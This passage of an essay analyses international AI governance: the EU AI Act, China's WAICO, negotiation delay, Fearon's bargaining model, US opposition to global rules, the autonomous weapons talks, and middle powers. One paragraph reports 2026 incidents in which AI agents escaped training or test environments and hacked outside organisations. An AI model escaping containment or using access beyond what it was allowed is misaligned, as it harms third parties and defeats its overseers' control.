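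More loosening may follow. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reports that in September member states were considering a separate proposal that would let AI companies claim a "legitimate interest" in using personal data. The privacy group NOYB wants governments to reject it.

In 2024 the EU looked like a constructive pusher because it passed the AI Act without waiting for other countries. It may now be becoming a conditional pusher. Raposo notes that talk around the amendments included "protecting Europe's competitiveness", and a government that puts competitiveness first will hesitate to stay far ahead of its rivals. The official reasons concern readiness, though, so this reading is partly a guess. Either way, if the EU asks other governments to copy its high-risk rules, they can now reply that the EU has not yet applied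 them itself.

Mariniello still expects companies to adapt their models to EU rules, because none wants to give up the European market. I think he is probably right about products, but the Act gives the EU less control over development. The Act treats a model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that Martens expects hundreds of models to pass within a few years. But the law mainly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and an American laboratory can keep its strongest model for its own research.

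### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has found more followers with a much less demanding text. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. By 9 November 2026 it had grown from 29 to 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect.

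Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Its purposes include addressing the risks of AI together. Its functions are to match supply with demand among members, build skills, align national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's work. None of these functions involves limiting how powerful AI systems can be, requiring tests before release or sending inspectors. The organization covers only civilian AI, so the military lead that Alder worries about is outside its scope.

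China can therefore promote the agreement while changing almost nothing at home, and it has plenty to offer other countries. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. Governments had asked the UN for similar help, so he judged the demand well. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the organization's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for affordable access to models and computing power and proposed a department for AI ethics.

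Liefferink and Wurzel's categories fit this case badly. China has binding AI rules at home, including one on labelling synthetic content, so it isn't simply a symbolic leader. But under the founding agreement, other members aren't asked to adopt those rules. China is promoting a forum. States that join mainly give China influence and customers, and their signatures do not reduce any danger from frontier AI.

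Magliveras thinks the organization might still adopt binding norms later, which the UN would then find hard to ignore. Its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 members would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. Technical standards are the most likely area for an early Chinese draft to become the text that others amend.

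No G7 or EU state was among Waico's original signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has publicly invited the United States to join. By Gruber's argument, the United States has little reason to accept, since a state that stays out misses some training and some influence over standards but is otherwise about as well off as before.

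### The objection that pushing costs nothing

Many of the governments that want limits on frontier AI have no frontier companies. A sceptic in Washington could say that they are asking other countries to bear the losses. Birch loses two points under the cap and Alder loses 16. Birch would support the cap even if it did only modest good, so Alder can learn very little from that support about whether the cap is wise. On this view, Alder can safely ignore the campaign.

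AI still endangers such countries, however. The Irish Times describes several incidents from 2026 in which AI systems broke into outside organizations. OpenAI's agents escaped their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a major software repository. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organizations after gaining internet access during a test. Google's Gemini breached outside companies in another test and, according to Google, stopped once it realized the companies were real. A country without an AI industry still has hospitals and banks that run on computers, and an agent on the internet can reach them from anywhere.

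This answers the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't give Alder a reason to listen. For that, Birch needs something that Alder or its companies want.

A state can gain from pushing ahead when it controls access to customers. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked the chatbot Grok after people used it to make deepfakes. A Lowy Institute article, summarised in Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), gives this example and argues that AI rules gain force when governments write them into trade agreements and make compliance a condition of market access. The EU has a bigger market and heavier penalties. A company that uses AI in ways the EU's AI Act prohibits risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

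Inputs could matter more, because they affect what companies can build as well as what they can sell. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers use to produce the most advanced chips. But in June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica, and for now they are helping to secure the supply of chips without making that supply conditional on a safety rule.

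Using either kind of leverage would hurt the state that used it. A government that blocks a model deprives its own businesses of it, and the Dutch would lose export income if they held back ASML's machines. By the sceptic's own standard, a state that accepted such losses would be much harder to dismiss. Blocking one chatbot over deepfakes is a much smaller step than withholding chipmaking machines until Washington accepts a cap on training.

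## When delaying pays

A state that dislikes a rule can also let the negotiations drag on, which draws less criticism than walking out. Alder has a strong reason to do this with the cap on training. If its rival would ignore the cap, each year of delay spares Alder 16 points, and even a cap that removed all of Alder's exposure would be worth only four points to Alder.

Other states delay for reasons unrelated to stopping the rule. A government that wants to speed up the talks needs to know each state's reason, because a concession that satisfies one state may not satisfy another.

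### Four kinds of delay

| Kind of delay | What the state does | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out for better terms | Names the clauses it dislikes and offers replacements | A concession on those clauses |
| Waiting for information | Names the open question and helps to pay for research on it | An answer |
| Waiting for a domestic mandate | Consults its parliament or ministries and gives a date | A decision at home |
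| Delay meant to kill the rule | Disputes procedure and finds new objections when others meet the old ones | Nothing, unless the others drop the rule |

Holding out makes sense when a state would accept the rule as it stands but expects the others to improve the offer.

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information could change the state's decision. Suppose nobody knows whether outside testing removes half of the danger from AI or only a tenth, and the two are equally likely. If Cedar signed now, it would gain 0.5 points a year in the first case and lose 2.3 in the second, an average loss of 0.9. It does better to wait for trials and sign only if they show that testing removes half of the danger. Birch faces the same uncertainty but would gain 1.4 points a year on average, so it should sign now rather than wait for the trials.

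Delaying to block a rule is rational for a state when no realistic offer would leave it better off than having no rule. Alder is in this position on the cap as long as its rival stays out.

A state that wants to block a rule has good reason to act like one that is holding out for better terms or waiting in good faith, since a request for more research sounds better than a veto. The most direct test is to give the state what it asks for. If it then signs, its request was sincere, and if it raises a new objection, the request probably wasn't. A less demanding test is to ask the state to observe part of the rule while talks continue. A government that only needs time can agree to this, but one that wants no rule will resist. Neither test is conclusive, because a delegation often speaks for several ministries that want different things, and new facts can justify a new objection.

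### Waiting for a mandate

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other and also with the people at home whose approval they need, such as legislators, ministries and industries. Putnam calls the agreements these people would approve a government's "win-set". A deal is possible only where the governments' win-sets overlap.

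A small win-set makes failure more likely because fewer deals can pass, but it also helps the negotiator, who can truthfully say that parliament would reject further concessions. An American president, for example, can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent, and foreign governments know how hard that is to get. Because such constraints help in bargaining, governments have a motive to exaggerate them. A delay to wait for domestic approval is more believable if the body deciding has real power over the outcome and has set a date for its decision, and if the government is urging it to approve. The European Commission, for instance, slowed the Council of Europe's treaty talks while it waited for authority to negotiate for the EU.

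Domestic politics can also speed up a negotiation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of the Kennedy Round, world trade talks held in the 1960s. Negotiators made the decisive concessions just before the US government's negotiating authority from Congress expired in 1967. The US government had not asked Congress for an extension, which convinced the other governments that the deadline was real. In the Uruguay Round, a later set of trade talks, negotiators let the same kind of deadline pass three times. Fearon suggests that the first deadline, in 1990, was less believable because the law already allowed for an extension.

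### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Researchers before Fearon mostly treated international cooperation as a problem of cheating. Two states would both gain by keeping an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other complied. Their usual solution was a lasting relationship, in which the threat of retaliation would outweigh the gain from cheating. Fearon points out that states must first agree on which deal to make, and that a lasting relationship can make this harder.

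Suppose two leading states, Fir and Hazel, would each prefer some cap on AI development to none. Fir wants to limit the computing power used in any single training run. Hazel has fewer chips and wants to limit each country's total computing power. In the bargaining phase of Fearon's model, each holds out for its preferred version until one gives way, and the lack of an agreement harms both in the meantime. In the enforcement phase that follows, each can cheat for a while before the other notices.

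Fearon works out the enforcement phase first, because states that expect an agreement to collapse have no reason to bargain hard over it. A state will keep an agreement if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

where *z* is what the agreement brings it in each period, *a* is what it gets while cheating unnoticed, *c* is what it loses in each period once cooperation has broken down, Δ is the time the other state takes to detect and respond to cheating, and *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future. An agreement is thus easier to enforce when inspectors work fast, when cheating brings little and when both states care about the distant future.

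If both versions of the cap pass this test, Fir and Hazel have a reason to contest which one they adopt. The winner gains the difference in value between its preferred deal and the other one, added up over the life of the agreement. Fearon models the contest as a war of attrition, in which holding out hurts each side and the first to quit gives up that gain.

This simplified version of Fearon's model ignores discounting and assumes that each state loses 1 unit for every month it waits. The better deal is worth 12 units more than the worse one. If Hazel gives way in a given month with probability *p*, Fir loses 1 unit by holding out for that month and expects to gain 12*p*. Fir has no reason to quit if 12*p* is more than 1 and should quit at once if it is less, so the standoff can continue only if the two are equal. Hazel must therefore concede at a rate of 1/12 a month. The same reasoning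 applies to Fir, so together they concede at a rate of 1/6 a month, and the expected delay is 6 months.

Now suppose the better deal is worth 36 more. Each state concedes at a rate of 1/36 a month, the combined rate is 1/18, and the expected delay is 18 months. The chance that they still have no agreement after a year rises from about 14% to 51%. In both cases, the two states' combined losses from waiting equal, on average, the extra value of the better deal.

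If the better deal brings 1 more a month, it is worth 12 more over a one-year agreement and 36 more over a three-year one. The longer agreement therefore takes three times as long to reach.

It is also safer against cheating. Suppose a cheat gains 2 extra a month for the three months before the other side finds out, or 6 in total, and then loses 1 for every month the agreement had left. Under a six-month agreement it loses only 3, so cheating pays. Under a one-year agreement it loses 9, and under a three-year agreement 33. (In the last months of any agreement with a fixed end, cheating pays anyway because there is little left to lose. Fearon regards this as a quirk of the mathematics.)

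These delays are a worst case, because they assume that neither state gives way on the first day. In other solutions to the model, one state may do so, and the average delay is shorter. Fearon also stresses that even the worst-case delays need not be very long. In one of his examples, where the prize is modest compared with the loss from waiting and leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time.

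The simple version gives an odd result when states lose different amounts by waiting. Each state's rate of conceding depends on what the *other* state loses by waiting, since that rate must keep the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If Hazel lost 3 a month and Fir only 1, Fir would concede faster, which seems backwards. Fearon gets a more sensible result by assuming that each state knows its own losses but not its rival's. States that lose less from having no agreement then hold out longer and usually get their way. Their waiting shows their rivals that they lose less, though both sides lose from the delay.

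A more damaging objection is that real negotiators can compromise. Fir and Hazel could limit both single runs and national totals, at levels between their demands. When each side knows what the other stands to lose and can make any offer, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement. Fearon concedes that the theory gives no clear answer under uncertainty, and argues that long standoffs remain possible because a tough state still needs to prove that it is tough. His historical cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. He could not measure how much leaders valued the future, so he compared agreements by how long the parties expected them to last. Territorial settlements, which states expect to be permanent, often take decades, while states reach deals to steady a currency quickly.

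The model covers only states that prefer every deal on the table to no deal, so it doesn't apply to Alder. It also implies that governments won't bargain seriously over an agreement they think they cannot enforce. They may sign something vague for political reasons or not bargain at all. American and Soviet arms talks in the 1950s followed this pattern, partly because the Soviet Union refused inspections. Serious bargaining began in the 1960s, over things each side could check from outside the other's territory, first nuclear tests in the atmosphere and later missiles that satellites could count. There is no comparable way to monitor AI from outside yet. Governments might therefore sign a weak declaration on frontier AI because they doubt they could catch a cheat, even if none of them is stalling.

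### What states do while they wait

Fearon's model leaves out what states build while they bargain, which affects the terms they can later demand. *Regional initiatives and the cost of delaying binding climate change agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2011) examines this effect with a model of pollution. When countries know that they will negotiate a binding treaty later, each pollutes more beforehand than it otherwise would. Part of the reason is ordinary free-riding. The other part is strategic, because a country that has committed itself to high emissions makes failed talks worse for the others, who will then offer more to prevent failure. Emissions stay higher even after the agreement, so delay does more damage than the pollution released during the talks.

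A government that expects a cap on computing power could reason in the same way. If negotiators are likely to set each country's limit in proportion to the computing power it already has, every data centre it finishes before the talks raises its limit. Britain's complaint about the base year in the Helsinki Protocol concerned the same kind of baseline. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by announcing early that they will use a baseline date in the past. The analogy with pollution is imperfect because building data centres gives a country useful AI, whereas cutting pollution costs it money. A country would build a great deal even if it expected no treaty, so a construction boom is poor evidence that it is preparing to bargain.

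### The American position in 2025 and 2026

The United States has opposed international control of AI in almost the same words since September 2025. That month Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that Washington "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States wanted countries to keep control of their own policies and preferred to work with like-minded nations. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The tone had changed since the previous year, when Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI.

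Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He gave this reason: "We're leading now over China by a lot" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The next day Kratsios returned to the Security Council and said that discussion "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", urging each country to regulate for itself (News, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). He left room for governments to share best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

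Six days later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor them for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". According to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so they had at least considered binding rules at home.

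Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November is harder to interpret, because reports quote it differently. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relies on reports from the White House press pool, has "any form of robust regulation". If Trump said "globalist", he was repeating his objection to international control and leaving domestic law open. If he said "robust", he was opposing strict rules of any origin, which would be hard to reconcile with the accord. He probably said "globalist", since it fits what he and Kratsios had said at the UN. But in both versions Trump also opposed anything that would "control" or "stifle" the technology, which is broad enough to cover domestic law. He also said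 that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Little of this looks like delay. A state holding out for better terms says which terms it wants, but the United States has not proposed its own text for a binding international rule. It also hasn't named a question that needs to be researched first or told other governments to wait for Congress. It rejects the very idea of a central authority and has said so openly in at least four speeches.

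The accord gives some reason to read the US position as a bid for different terms. In it, the largest American companies agreed to outside auditing of frontier models, which is roughly what a testing rule would require. Governments could each make such audits compulsory under national law and accept one another's results, without a central body. That would meet the objection Kratsios raised and require little change in American companies' practices, though the United States would still need to pass a law. There is no sign that it has proposed this. Its talks with China about AI incidents show that it will deal with another state when it finds that useful, but those talks concern communication, not limits.

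Fearon's account of the 1950s suggests that a state that appears to refuse any agreement may be waiting for a better one. American officials then appeared to prefer an arms race to any agreement with Moscow, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was holding out for better terms. In a memo of June 1955, he argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up forever and that American strength was bargaining power, not to be "cheaply relinquished". Trump's remark about leading China could come from similar reasoning, but he added that the United States would "keep it that way" and has not described any later agreement that the lead would help secure. On the public record, refusal describes his position better than delay. A private memo like Dulles's could change that, though outsiders might not see it for decades.

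### The talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons show delay more clearly, because governments have been negotiating over an actual text. Once a person activates such a weapon, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that some of these weapons don't use AI, and that a drone whose operator picks every target doesn't count as one. Unlike talks on frontier AI, these talks cover only weapons, including some without AI, but the states with the most to lose are again the ones that have the technology.

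The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts finished on 4 September 2026 and adopted their report unanimously, a transcript shows (United Nations, 2026).

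That consensus came after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*. This was a clear case of holding out for better terms, since the two states objected to a particular clause and accepted the report once it was removed.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. The vote does not commit the convention to negotiate.

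The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and had stalled by noon. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part in the debate, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. Delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. On the Thursday Russia demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Russia had used the same tactic over observers at the annual meeting two years earlier, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) describes.

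Procedural quarrels and unrelated edits are signs that a state is delaying to kill a rule. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation was not acting in good faith. Campaigners said Russia wanted to avoid criticism in open session of its own alleged use in Ukraine of the weapons under discussion, a motive compatible with wanting to kill the rule.

The United States proposed five years of negotiations, while seven states, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted a treaty within one year. The diplomats who criticised Russia said that the Americans, by contrast, were looking for a statement everyone could accept. A five-year timetable is consistent with all four kinds of delay, since a government might want the time to study the weapons, consult its armed forces, wear down the other side or finish deploying what it has. An offer to observe some limits during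 those five years would have helped to show which kind of delay this was, but the reports mention no such offer.

Russia's conduct may also have suited other states. One diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied in effect that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Under a consensus rule, such states benefit from the delay without needing to cause it, so observers who look only at the most vocal objector will underestimate the opposition.

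The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", and the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had to draft only elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself, so if Russia meant to end the process, it failed. But Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The question of legal force will not return until 2028, and the states that opposed a binding treaty will be able to block it again then.

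Fearon's model may explain why delay carries so little risk in this setting. In most negotiations among many states, a country that holds out too long risks the others making a deal without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s by signalling that they might form their own free trade area if talks on the Single European Act stalled. A consensus rule removes this risk, because a single objection prevents adoption. Russia could lose goodwill by holding out in Geneva, but the other 127 parties could not adopt an agreement over its objection.

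The majority can restore the risk of exclusion by leaving the convention. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should prepare for a process outside it, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s and had a treaty banning them by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The same three states would probably not sign an autonomous weapons treaty made this way, and by Gruber's argument the threat of exclusion would put little pressure on states that lose nothing by staying out.

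## When holding back pays

Nine states abstained in October's vote on an autonomous weapons treaty. They neither promoted the treaty nor blocked it, and each can still join either side. Holding back lets a state keep that choice open for as long as doing so is useful.

A state that holds back lets the others go ahead and decides later whether to join them, while a state that delays tries to slow them down. Cedar, which does better to wait for trials of outside testing, would be delaying if it asked everyone else to wait for the results too. A neutral state supports nobody, but a state that holds back will trade its support for something it wants. It also need not be a free rider, which enjoys the safety that other countries' restraint brings without restraining itself. It might comply in full, for instance by requiring the tests at home, and still keep its signature to bargain with.

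### What makes it rational

Holding back suits a state that has little to gain or lose from a rule. Elm loses one point under the cap on training, and its exposure to the danger is three points, so it breaks even if the cap removes a third of the danger. A small favour from either side could then decide its position.

A state that can't yet tell how much a rule will burden it also has reason to wait, if it can join later on the same terms. The September 2026 call for human control of frontier AI is still open to new signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), so a government loses little by waiting to see what comes of it.

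Some governments hold back because they lack the officials to do anything else. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) quotes a document in which the African Union complains that most meetings on AI governance take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive. It also quotes a 2024 statement from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that 118 UN members, mostly in the Global South, were missing from the major AI governance initiatives.

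States that depend on both leading powers have another reason to avoid committing. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, gives the example of South Korea, an American ally that sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. If South Korea sided firmly with either power, the other could retaliate.

The state also needs something that others will want more as time passes. Suppose a testing agreement takes effect once 20 states ratify it, and 19 have done so. Birch gains three points a year, or $6 billion, if the agreement takes effect, so it would pay a lot for one more ratification. Elm could ask for a large share of that sum, unless another undecided state offered to ratify for less. But once a twentieth state has ratified, Elm's ratification is worth little to Birch. An input such as memory chips keeps its value longer, because the members will still need chips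 after the agreement takes effect.

Holding back fails when other states settle the rule first. The state that held back then loses its bargaining power and its chance to change the text, and according to Gruber's argument, it may have to join on terms it dislikes.

Holding back also fails when a leading state demands a choice. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology "never pays off in the long term", as The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* reports. Governments could ignore that warning, but if Washington made access to chips or models depend on the choice, a state that relied on both the US and such a regime would have to give one up.

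### The swing-state argument

Tran argues that some uncommitted states can gain influence as well as avoid trouble. These "technological swing states" are middle powers that have real technical capacity and ties to both leading states but cannot impose rules on others.

The argument starts from the premise that even full access to an AI model's parameters may not explain why it gave a particular answer, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and disclosure instead. The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, which creates an opening for a third country whose audits both trust. Nobody knows whose technology or rules will prevail, so a state that commits early may be tied to the losing side.

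Tran describes three ways of using this position. South Korea hedges. After the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories, which gave the companies time to rearrange their investments. Singapore works with each power on selected subjects and publishes audit and risk-management methods that fit several countries' rules. India tries to change the focus of the discussion. When it hosted the G20 in 2023, it moved the emphasis from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran reports that some of this language was adopted in later AI negotiations.

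The evidence is these three case studies. Tran borrows ideas from network theory but does not measure any country's position in a network, and does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies or that the paper offers a full causal theory. The cases can't show that ambiguity produced the influence, because they include no comparable state that committed early. South Korea's leverage may simply come from its factories, which Tran expected to make over 60% of the world's memory chips. No leading state in these cases accepted a swing state's audit of the other leading state's AI, the service that swing states can sell according to the theory.

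Singapore later signed the September call. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. India did not sign. Tran's account is consistent with both decisions, so it is more useful for describing what swing states do than for predicting it.

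### ASEAN's many partners

ASEAN deals as a group with several powers at once. Turobov and colleagues collected 327 official documents on AI from four international forums, covering 2015 to 2024, including 85 from ASEAN. They used a language model to do an initial sort by theme and checked the quotations by hand. In 2024 ASEAN committed to working with the United States on compatible approaches to AI governance. It "noted" China's governance initiative and capacity-building plan, acknowledging them without endorsing them. With India, it supported joint work on skills, infrastructure and risk management.

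The three researchers conclude from this that ASEAN makes the major powers engage on its terms. The documents can't establish that, because they record only what ASEAN told each partner, and friendly wording is easy to offer. Better evidence of leverage would be a case in which Washington or Beijing improved an offer to keep ASEAN from moving closer to the other.

Outside powers compete for influence in Southeast Asia. NBR's *Codeveloping the Model* compares American and Chinese work with ASEAN on AI and lists US tariffs among the obstacles to closer cooperation with Washington. EIAS's *From Connectivity to Compliance* proposes the EU's AI Act as a baseline that could shape EU trade talks with ASEAN.

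### AI rules in trade agreements

States that don't want to choose between American and Chinese rules can write some with their neighbours. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that regional groups can act while global talks stall. According to Huxiu's summary of the article, this is because these groups have fewer members, whose positions are closer together. One possible template is the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia, which names AI as a subject for cooperation and has binding provisions on data flows.

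ASEAN has finished negotiating a larger agreement of this kind, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, and planned to sign it in November 2026. It covers digital trade, payments, data, cyber security and emerging technology, according to techUK's *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* describes it as legally binding and quotes an ASEAN official who expects it to harmonise AI standards across the region.

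The agreement's obligations on AI are less clear. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, expected the agreement to require common safeguards for "high-impact" models. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's later *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* mentions only cooperation on AI. Both could be accurate, but a binding agreement can also include provisions that only promise cooperation.

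Even a strict clause would leave much the same gap as the EU's AI Act, because it would cover what companies sell in the region but not what they train elsewhere. Huxiu's summary also concedes that one large economy might dominate a regional group and developers could face different standards in each region. Trade agreements are a plausible substitute for global rules on AI products, but they can't replace a cap on training.

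### Britain

Britain did not sign the September call, which Finland and Norway had organised. In the same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" in *PM speech at UNGA* (2026) and promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants one set of global principles and standards that each country carries out in its own way, as G20 members did after the 2008 financial crisis. He also announced a new AI defence partnership with the United States.

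Critics said Britain should have signed. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* contrasts this criticism with Burnham's promise that the G20 plan would bring in initiatives such as Norway's. The promise offers an alternative to signing but doesn't explain why Britain could not do both. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that, before meeting Trump, Burnham also said he wanted to "assure President Trump" that Britain would seek a balance between stifling AI and releasing models without safeguards.

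Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought the government would want to stay in step with Washington partly because Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has special access to American systems. But he still saw no reason not to sign. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan has said that Britain is the only country outside the United States that can examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. This access rests on voluntary agreements with the companies.

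On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds raised a similar concern, saying that Britain could lose access to frontier models if a law forced developers to accept independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He was speaking about British law, but the September call also asks for mandatory testing, so the same concern would apply to it. That doesn't prove it was the reason in September.

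Britain doesn't always follow the United States in refusing to sign AI agreements. Neither country signed the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder national security questions. Downing Street denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. A year later, Britain signed principles on military AI that the United States and China declined to sign, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*.

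By December Britain was no longer holding back in general. In November it had agreed with Norway to promote compatible approaches to AI governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Burnham then proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under it, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and governments should keep the technology from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

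Britain is pushing ahead with its own text. France, which promotes the Paris Call, didn't sign the September call either. A government may therefore decline to sign because it prefers a different draft.

Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico analysis, says that few people know what form the Compact will take and that Britain will probably begin with private talks instead of pressing the matter in Miami. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The G20 works by consensus, so a British draft has to be acceptable to both, which is easiest if it asks for little.

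### India

India's stated aims for AI governance don't explain why it didn't sign. At the summit it hosted in February 2026, companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in under-represented languages, neither of which limits what a frontier model can do. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw presented these promises as a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

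In July India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the UN's Global Dialogue that developing countries must close their gaps in capacity before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance. Singh also called the UN the right place for the discussion (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). Foreign minister S. Jaishankar told the General Assembly in September that countries should be free to build their own models according to national priorities (IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026)). That same week Jaishankar urged developing countries not to let others push their concerns aside (Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*).

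Much of this is compatible with the September call for UN members to explore an institution under the UN and for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and evaluation. The most likely point of conflict is the freedom to build models. Testing would not remove that freedom, but a later cap on training might. India would then, like Cedar, have good reason to support testing and hesitate over the cap. This is a guess based on India's interests, and its ministers' statements don't confirm it. On the public record, India is pushing ahead on access to AI while holding back on limits.

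### Paying undecided states to join

A side payment is money, technology, access or a concession on another subject, given in return for joining an agreement. A state should accept no less than its net loss from the rule, *C* − *rE*, plus anything it would lose by offending the other camp.

If testing removes half of the danger, Elm gains 1.5 points from the testing rule but loses six, a net loss of 4.5 points, or $90 million a year. If Alder also threatens to withdraw AI services worth $40 million a year to Elm, the price rises to $130 million, which Birch can still easily afford from its $6 billion gain.

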